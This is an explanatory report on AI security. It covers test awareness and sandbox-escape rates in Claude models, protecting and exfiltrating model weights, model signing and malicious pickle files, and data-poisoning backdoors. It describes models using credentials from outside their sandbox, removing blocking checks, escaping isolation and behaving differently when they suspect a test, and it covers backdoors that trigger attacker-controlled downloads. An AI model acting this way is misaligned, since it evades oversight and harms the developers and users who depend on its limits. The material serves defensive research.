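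This matters for one of the most encouraging results of the autumn. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

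| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, although 3.1% still means more than 50 scenarios. Training may have taught the newer model to respect boundaries. The model may also have become better at recognising a staged temptation, and a task that only an escape can solve is fairly easy to recognise. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree in their analyses of the July incident over whether improved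 training or awareness of the test was responsible.

Anthropic inspects a model's internal workings for suspicion of being tested that the model never puts into words. On that measure, awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The objection is fair, because a reader who knows that the test influenced the model, but not in which direction, cannot correct the 3.1%.

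The one careful comparison suggests that a test can overstate how often models fail in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

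The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

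A pass from a model that suspects a test is therefore evidence of how it acts under that suspicion, and it could behave better or worse in real use. Harmful behaviour in a test deserves more weight than a pass. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and that models from other companies behaved similarly. They recommend treating harmful acts in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. A model can also wrongly conclude that real people are simulated, as Mythos 5 did in July. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

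Testers can try to make their environments more convincing, but OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may easily spot a setting that fooled the last. Models can recognize even simulations built on real conversations if the tool responses are inconsistent. OpenAI therefore also monitors its models in training and real use, and runs auditing agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. The audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. Records of real use avoid the problem of an artificial setting, but most exist only after the developer releases the model.

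## Keeping stored weights and data secret

Every test and public service needs a working copy of the model's weights, and a thief has to steal only one of them. In 2024 RAND noted that some leading models already took up a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more. The security of each copy depends on where it is stored or sent and who can read it there.

### Where a weights file travels

During training, thousands of GPUs each hold part of the weights in memory. The training program regularly saves the whole set to disk as a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A long run leaves many checkpoints. An engineer who can log in to the training machines may be able to copy one, and so may any code the training program loads, including a malicious package. If the developer rents the machines, the cloud company's administrators also control them.

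The finished file goes into central storage, and copies go into backups. An outsider with a stolen credential or an administrator with a valid one can access it there. Someone could also steal a disk.

Researchers then want to use the file to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task, or to study how it works inside. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives users full access to the weights, which is enough to copy them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart adds that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expects this to become rarer.

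To serve the public, the developer sends the weights to servers, often in several data centres, over links that somebody might tap. Each server holds the weights in memory in readable form because it has to calculate with them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list who could read them there: the host's operating system or the software that runs its virtual machines, another customer on the same machine, or someone with physical access.

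Users of a model can copy some of what it does without access to its weights file. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers it collected through mass automated queries (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026). Guarding the file doesn't prevent this method, called distillation, but limiting how much each customer can ask slows it down.

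### One key locked inside another

Encryption at rest protects a file stored on a disk. Encrypting a terabyte is easy, but looking after the key is difficult. Large systems usually use two keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption.

Before writing a weights file, the storage system requests a data key, which is a random 256-bit number, from a key management service. The service returns two copies of the key, one readable and one encrypted with a master key that never leaves the service. The storage system encrypts the weights with the readable copy, erases that copy, and stores the encrypted copy of the key beside the file.

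To open the file later, a server sends the service the encrypted data key and its own credential. The service checks whether that credential allows use of the master key, logs the request, decrypts the data key and returns it. The server can then decrypt the weights.

A thief who steals the disk or a backup therefore gets the file and its key only in encrypted form. The developer never has to send the terabyte file to the key service, and can replace the master key by re-encrypting the 32-byte data key instead of the whole file.

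The separation works best when different people run the two systems. A storage administrator can then copy the file but not read it, and a key administrator does not have the file. The Frontier Model Forum recommends dividing duties this way so that no single person or team can carry out an operation with a broad impact. The separation is lost if one administrator role in a cloud account covers both storage and keys.

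These measures don't stop an attacker who holds a valid credential. The key service decrypts the data key for any valid employee session, including one that an attacker has taken over. A server that handles public requests must be able to open the weights file at any time without human approval, so an attacker who takes over that server doesn't need a person's credential.

### Three exposures

Hurel and colleagues describe three cases in which data leaked through access that somebody had granted or left open. Encryption at rest would not have prevented any of these leaks.

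The largest leak involved weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, without technical limits on what they could do with the files. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network from which nobody can recall a file.

In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence team reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot sold by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. The attackers used the tokens to export large volumes of those records, which they searched for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords.

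The third case was much smaller. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a contractor had left open a folder of guidance on which websites its workers should use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that anyone misused it. This was an ordinary mistake at a supplier, where Anthropic's own storage controls did not apply.

### Fewer people, for less time

The obvious remedy is to give fewer people access to the weights, but how few is a matter of dispute. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 insisted on a number in the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or impractical. For a system meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND suggested limits that depend on the kind of access:

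| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on what comes out | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making a new copy of the weights | 20 |

Access should also expire. An engineer who needs the weights for a repair asks for permission, receives a credential that works for perhaps an hour, and has to ask again the next day, so a credential stolen last month is useless. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Automated accounts are easy to overlook when reviewing access because no person logs in to them.

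Two-person approval protects against an insider who acts alone and an outsider who has taken over one insider's account. One person requests access, and the system grants it only after another approves. Anthropic adopted this for access to weights in 2025. RAND warns that there must be no way around it, such as an emergency option that lets one person force a change through. Servers that load weights automatically can't wait for two people each time, so the rule has to apply to changes in the code they run.

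RAND would also stop even authorised staff from reading the file directly. Staff would instead use a program that performs a few approved operations. Its designers have to think carefully about each one, because even a function that returns a single number from the file can let a user extract the whole file by calling it repeatedly.

All these measures reduce the chance that the wrong person gets in, but they do little once someone is in. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte takes 13 minutes to copy, so an intruder with a one-hour credential could finish well before it expires.

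### Capping what can leave

A cap on outbound bandwidth can make model weights too slow to steal while leaving enough capacity for normal use, because the weights are much larger than the questions and answers. Sending a file of S bytes at r bits per second takes t = 8S/r seconds, so one terabyte takes 8 trillion/r seconds.

A thief may not need all of a terabyte-sized weight file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, and that part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

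| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last two rates are RAND's examples. The first is a quota for one researcher, and the second is a limit on one server. RAND suggests allowing perhaps 50 accounts with the researcher quota. An attacker who controlled all of them would need 20 months for a terabyte and only two months for the smaller file.

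A cap of 10 megabits a second gives a security team about a day to notice a theft in the bad case, but this helps only if someone is watching. The developer therefore also needs alarms for signs such as an unusual rise in traffic or very long connections.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about caps on outbound data. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How tight a cap can be depends largely on what the machines do. A research server can run with a tight cap. A site that sends the public a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs at least 32 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. A thief who used the whole allowance would interrupt the service and probably be noticed, but one who used a tenth of it could take a terabyte in about a month and might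 not be.

Anthropic, an early adopter of limits on outbound bandwidth, announced "preliminary" controls that can block suspicious traffic when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had compromised much of the company's systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. Anthropic also found that the work, which required it to learn how data was leaving its systems, helped it detect other problems. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

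The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting every system that reads the weights into an isolated enclave in one building. It enforces the cap on outgoing data in hardware, so that the limit holds even if every other control fails. To save bandwidth, a server could remove a model's written reasoning before sending an answer. Anything larger than the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks under guard, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. According to the draft, the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs they need to send. The cap also can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the building needs its own controls.

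### Proving what code holds the key

Encryption at rest leaves the weights exposed in the memory of the server that uses them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them there. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine with keys that the host's software never has, so the host's administrator cannot read it. The key service requires proof of where the data key is going, a procedure called remote attestation.

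The chain of trust starts in the factory, where the manufacturer builds a secret key into each processor and issues a certificate for it. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software that changes if anyone alters that software. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the factory secret. The GPU signs a similar report about itself.

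The virtual machine sends both reports to the key service. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it releases the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.

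A stolen credential is no longer enough, because the thief also has to run approved code on genuine hardware. But the proof covers only which code is running. If the approved program has a flaw, an attacker who uses it to get inside can read the weights just as the program can. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that current chips cannot stop someone from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

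#### What it costs

Measured slowdowns vary a lot. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. They compared performance with protection on and off on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With well-chosen settings, a large model answered users about 1.5% more slowly on four GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. Some unmodified software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely from encrypting traffic between GPUs.

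Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU, and found that the GPU's own arithmetic was not slower. Each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simplified test that sent about 181 commands for every step of an answer, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence and sent it as a single command, the factor fell to 1.04.

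In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a larger slowdown on the older H100 chip. Without protection, the same cloud machine produced 17.7% more text with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one. With protection on, answers took 21% and 27% longer, respectively, and the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users. They suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity. They had turned off Secure Boot, which checks the software a machine starts with, so their machine was not set up as a secure service would be.

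*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of only 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, and the loss shrank as the machine handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. Software and workload therefore seem to matter at least as much as the chip, and a developer should measure the loss on its own service before deciding that it is too large.

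#### Attacks on the hardware

Physical attacks are a more serious objection. Several teams have recently placed a small device between a processor and its memory chips, where manufacturers had relied on encryption alone to protect data. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites WireTap, which broke an older Intel design in 2025. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, lists two more attacks from a 2026 security conference: Battering RAM, which needs only cheap equipment, and TEE.fail.

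TEE.fail works on the current generation of memory. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it extracted a key that Intel processors use to certify their reports, and reopened a known leak in AMD's system. Stealing the Intel key is more serious than reading one machine's memory, because someone who has it could sign a false report on an unprotected computer, and a remote key service might accept the report and release the weights' data key. Guards at the developer's own data centre would not help, because the attacker can use a machine bought elsewhere. One way to address this, which *Proof of Cloud* pursues, is to verify which data centre a virtual machine is running in as well as what it is running.

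*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys. A chip whose secret has been extracted can no longer credibly prove that its firmware is up to date.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the virtual machine on the main processor holds the code and data before the GPU receives them, and has full rights to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore also access the GPU's work.

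Thiergart and colleagues note that chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Confidential computing is still a good defence against a cloud administrator or a remote intruder who has taken over the host. To defend against a state agency that can open the server or buy an identical one, a developer needs guarded buildings and its own record of which machines may receive keys.

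### Five levels, and who claims to have reached them

In 2024 RAND set out five security levels for weights, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The measures listed here are a small selection:

| Level | Should stop | Measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, access limited to relevant staff, a log of who opened the file |
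| 2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management service, physical security keys for staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, programs that prevent direct copying, approval by several people |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Output limits in hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
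| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Keeping weights on a laptop does not meet level 2. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep out everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND said that level 5 was not achievable at the time and that confidential computing was not yet ready for production. Cloud companies now rent out GPUs with confidential computing built in, which is probably the clearest progress since then.

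Companies' claims are harder to judge. In 2025 Anthropic announced protections with more than 100 controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, which is close to RAND's level 3. In April 2026 the company decided that its new Mythos model would attract attackers with far greater resources. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the targets Anthropic had set. All of this comes from Anthropic, and a list of measures does not show how well they would hold up against a determined intruder.

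Level 5 exists only as a plan. Thiergart and her colleagues belong to a non-profit task force, whose technical group of about 100 people includes engineers from the leading developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its draft therefore starts with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants chips that protect their own memory, because NVIDIA's Blackwell still depends on the main processor for that. It doubts that private companies can vet their staff well enough without a government's help. IFP, an American think tank, has published a proposal for a national effort to reach level 5, written by people who helped write the RAND levels.

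The levels may also offer less protection than they used to. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network, typically for less than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker. The network had no active defenders, so the comparison is rough, but a developer that was safe from small criminals in 2024 may no longer be.

The techniques behind a model are harder to protect than its weights, which are a single file that can be locked up. The techniques are scattered through source code, messages and people's heads, and someone can give them away in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal them.

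### Keeping less, and deleting it properly

Developers can limit what could leak by deleting user logs, old checkpoints and test transcripts as soon as they have served their purpose. However, old records also help in investigations, as Anthropic's saved transcripts did. A reasonable compromise is to set a retention period for each kind of data, move older records to storage that few people can open, and delete them when the period ends unless investigators need them.

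Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, and copies survive in backups. With envelope encryption, the developer can instead destroy every copy of the data key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, wherever they are. This fails if somebody has saved a decrypted copy, and destroying a key by mistake can make the data permanently unreadable. At level 5, RAND would accept that risk and allow no spare way to recover a key.

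Deleting stored data also does not remove it from a model already trained on it. Hurel and colleagues cite research that recovered pieces of training data by querying trained models. To keep a promise to delete someone's records, a developer has to delete them before training or retrain the model without them.

### Letting outsiders test without handing over the file

Independent testers need access to models that developers are trying to secure, and LLaMA showed the risk of sending them the weights. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, distinguish three levels of access. At the first, a tester sends questions and reads answers. At the second, the tester can also, for example, see how likely the model thought each possible next word was, or fine-tune it on their own data. At the third, the tester can examine everything, including the weights and the training data.

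The first two don't require the tester to have the file. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the tester gets a credential that covers only the agreed work and expires when that work ends. Someone who steals the credential could still use it to distill the model or study how it refuses requests.

An outside tester can work with a model's weights without receiving a copy. The developer sets up a machine from which nobody can export files, and the tester sends in code or works there in person. The results leave through a channel that limits how much data can pass and that the developer can review. RAND describes a narrower option for a developer's own trusted researchers, which might also suit some outsiders. One function runs the model on an input and returns the result, and another returns the gradients, which measure how a change in the input would change that result. Together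 they would support many experiments, including some kinds of fine-tuning, without letting users read the weights directly.

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the weights riskier than permission to read them, because a tester, or someone using the tester's account, could remove the model's safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. A developer can limit the damage by letting testers change only a temporary copy and destroying it afterwards.

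The tester's own records also need protection, because transcripts of a successful test can show an attacker which methods work. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts cover how testers store and eventually destroy these records, and that both sides close unused accounts at the end. These recommendations come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and nobody has yet measured how well they work together.

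The drawback of this arrangement is that the developer controls what the tester can see. A tester who can only put questions to a model and read its answers may misjudge why it behaves as it does, and one who works on the developer's machine depends on the developer to provide the right model and complete records. When METR investigated OpenAI's July incident on site, OpenAI chose the period METR could examine. An agreement should therefore specify in advance which model version, records and period the tester can examine, and let the tester publish any refusal by the developer.

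## Keeping stored models and data unaltered

Encryption and access limits keep a stored model secret, but a user also needs to know that the file is the one its developer made. Someone with permission to write to the storage may have changed it, or the user may have downloaded a convincing copy made by a stranger. Tampering with training data or reference documents is even harder to notice, because there are many files and they often change for legitimate reasons.

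### Checking one model file

Suppose a company publishes a model as a weights file, a settings file and a tokenizer file, which the model uses to split text into pieces. The company first runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash. Changing a single byte, even in a terabyte file, changes about half of the hash's bits.

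Publishing the hash beside the file lets users detect a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The company keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature for the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature for a different hash.

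A format released in June 2025 lets a publisher sign a whole model with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest and then signs the manifest. The customer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.

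If one byte of the weights has changed, they no longer match the manifest, so the first check fails and the customer should not load the model. An attacker could edit the manifest to match the altered weights, but then the signature check would fail. If the attacker also signed the edited manifest with another key, the first two checks would pass, and only the check on the signer's identity would expose the tampering. IBM therefore has users of its signed models specify the IBM email address that should have signed them.

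Sigstore, a public signing service, lets publishers avoid long-lived private keys, which are hard to protect. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the service issues a certificate that ties the signing key to the signer's identity, and the verifier also checks that a public log called Rekor contains the signature. Publishers can search the log for signatures made under their identity that they didn't make. NVIDIA already signs each model version in its catalogue in the new format.

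Hashing a very large file takes time, and every change to a model requires a new hash and a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a faster method that hashes on the GPU and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The software splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left. In a terabyte file split into one-megabyte blocks, a change to one block requires rehashing only that block and about 20 pairs of hashes.

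### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that the holder of a key signed exactly this file. If the file was harmful when it was signed, the signature is still valid and protects the harmful version from alteration. Google (2023) acknowledged early in its work on model signing that users cannot learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature. Sharif, in a draft internet standard, notes that signing a model's files doesn't cover the data used to build the model or the answers it produces.

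People who run models on their own computers usually run a quantized copy instead of the signed file. The copy, often made by a third party, stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined how many of these copies an outsider could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for such copies, 198 contained weights in that format. None of the 198 recorded enough about the software and machine used for the conversion for an outsider to repeat it exactly. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, pass a test of this kind.

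The result of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping, and GGUF has no field for the missing information, so the result is less damning than it sounds. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. They matched seven exactly after working out two details missing from the repositories' descriptions. They also found a compiler setting that made all the machines they tested produce identical files with almost no loss of quality, so publishers could easily fix much of the problem. Until they do, an attacker can hide tampering among the small differences between machines. A statistical check could miss slight changes to about 0.2% of the weights.

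The person who makes a quantized copy could sign it, but the signature would show only who made it. Repeating the conversion doesn't help if the original model was malicious, because a faithful conversion preserves whatever was wrong with the original.

### Files that run code when opened

Most AI software is written in Python, whose traditional format for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Some of these instructions can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. Loading a malicious model in this format may therefore run the attacker's code before anyone uses the model.

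Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, avoids this by storing only the weight values, so loading a file doesn't call any functions specified in it. But Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file in March 2025. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file in the repository, and older software may still load it.

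Scanners offer some protection. They search a pickle file, without running it, for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so they miss any dangerous function that isn't on the list. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The files were faulty, and the scanner stopped with an error when it reached a fault, whereas Python runs the instructions that come before the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner to detect threats in faulty files.

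A restricted loader instead allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main library for building models, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model this loader would refuse. Some library makers turn the loader off to keep their models working, which leaves users relying on scanners again.

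PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions its models legitimately need, then blocks the rest. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do damage with the permitted functions.

A sandbox limits the damage if these checks fail. A user can open an unfamiliar pickle file in a sandbox with no credentials and no network access, convert the weights to safetensors, and take out only the converted file. This removes code hidden in the file, but not bad behaviour that the model learned in training.

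### The fake Privacy Filter

A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which reached Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, shows that the format of the weights is only part of the problem. The real Privacy Filter, released the month before, finds and removes personal details from text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake repository used OpenAI's description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) traces the harm to an ordinary script that users were instructed to run. On Windows, the script installed software that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

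The repository received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical script. Hugging Face has removed the fake repository.

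Checking hashes would not have helped anyone who took the hashes from the fake page. Checking for OpenAI's signature would have exposed the copy if OpenAI had signed the original and the user had thought to look. A signature on the script would not have covered the commands it fetched from a public web page, which the attacker could change without touching the repository.

Running the software in a sandbox helped HiddenLayer see where it sent stolen data. But the software also checked whether it was in a virtual machine or under analysis, so a test in which nothing happens is weak evidence that a download is safe. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine instead of cleaning it, and not to log in to anything from it before then. Victims also had to replace their credentials and end their browser sessions, since a stolen session can get past two-factor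 authentication.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can leave every file intact and every signature valid, because it corrupts the training data before the model is trained and signed. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behavior only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each document began with normal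 text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked about equally well at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-weight models. The attack failed with 100 documents. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. There too, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

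Producing gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, a different backdoor slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text. Several 2026 studies have tried to fill these gaps.

#### Getting the documents in

Most training text comes from the web, and developers filter it heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in a public comment would survive this filtering. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 web pages from Common Crawl, a large public collection. They simulated planted comments without posting any. The text extractor kept 71.9% of them, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives about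 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. A program that posts comments automatically could manage that.

Poisoned data may already have reached a released model. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get round the model's safety limits.

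#### From gibberish to actions

In the most worrying follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script that the attacker controlled. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts when the poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents.

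| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean ones on ability tests, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. However, Hu and colleagues needed far more than 250 poisoned documents for these results. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, in a single training run. It seems harder to poison a model into taking a harmful action than into producing gibberish.

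Two studies disagree on whether larger models are at greater risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack was stronger on larger models, but their largest model was small by commercial standards. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and found that larger models kept less of this preference after further training on clean data. The two studies planted very different behaviours, which may explain the disagreement.

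#### Why filters and audits miss it

Removing suspicious text before training may not prevent poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love the United Kingdom, for example, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the country, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, even when the filter was a model given a full description of the attack. The share of poisoned examples mattered here, not the number, so the 250-document result doesn't hold for every kind of poisoning.

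Examining the finished model helps a little. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. Three methods that search automatically for harmful inputs never found a trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidate words in turn worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure that a list includes it.

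Hu and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on clean data and should also limit what an agent can do. An agent in a sandbox that blocks connections to unknown destinations can't download the attacker's script, whatever the trigger was.

### Records of origin and versions

Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has done to it since. It is central to the advice in *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend signing each original dataset and having whoever changes it sign the new version. They also recommend storing every lasting change as a new database entry and leaving the old entry in place. Before each training run, they advise developers to check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, to stop the run and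 audit the data.

Suppose the company retrains its chart model every month on a growing set of examples. It gives each month's set a version number and a manifest, and the training log records which version each model was trained on. If someone later finds planted examples that arrived in March, the company can tell that they did not affect the February model but may have affected every model since. Without those records, it would have to suspect all of them. Speakers at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed extending the signed manifests used for models to datasets, so that one file could record both.

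The agencies also explain two cheap attacks on public datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download from it. In some cases, an effective attack costs as little as $60. Dataset curators can counter this by publishing a hash of each item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. The second attack targets Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker can make edits just before a snapshot, leaving editors too little time to reverse them. Randomising the order of the snapshot or freezing edits for review would make this harder.

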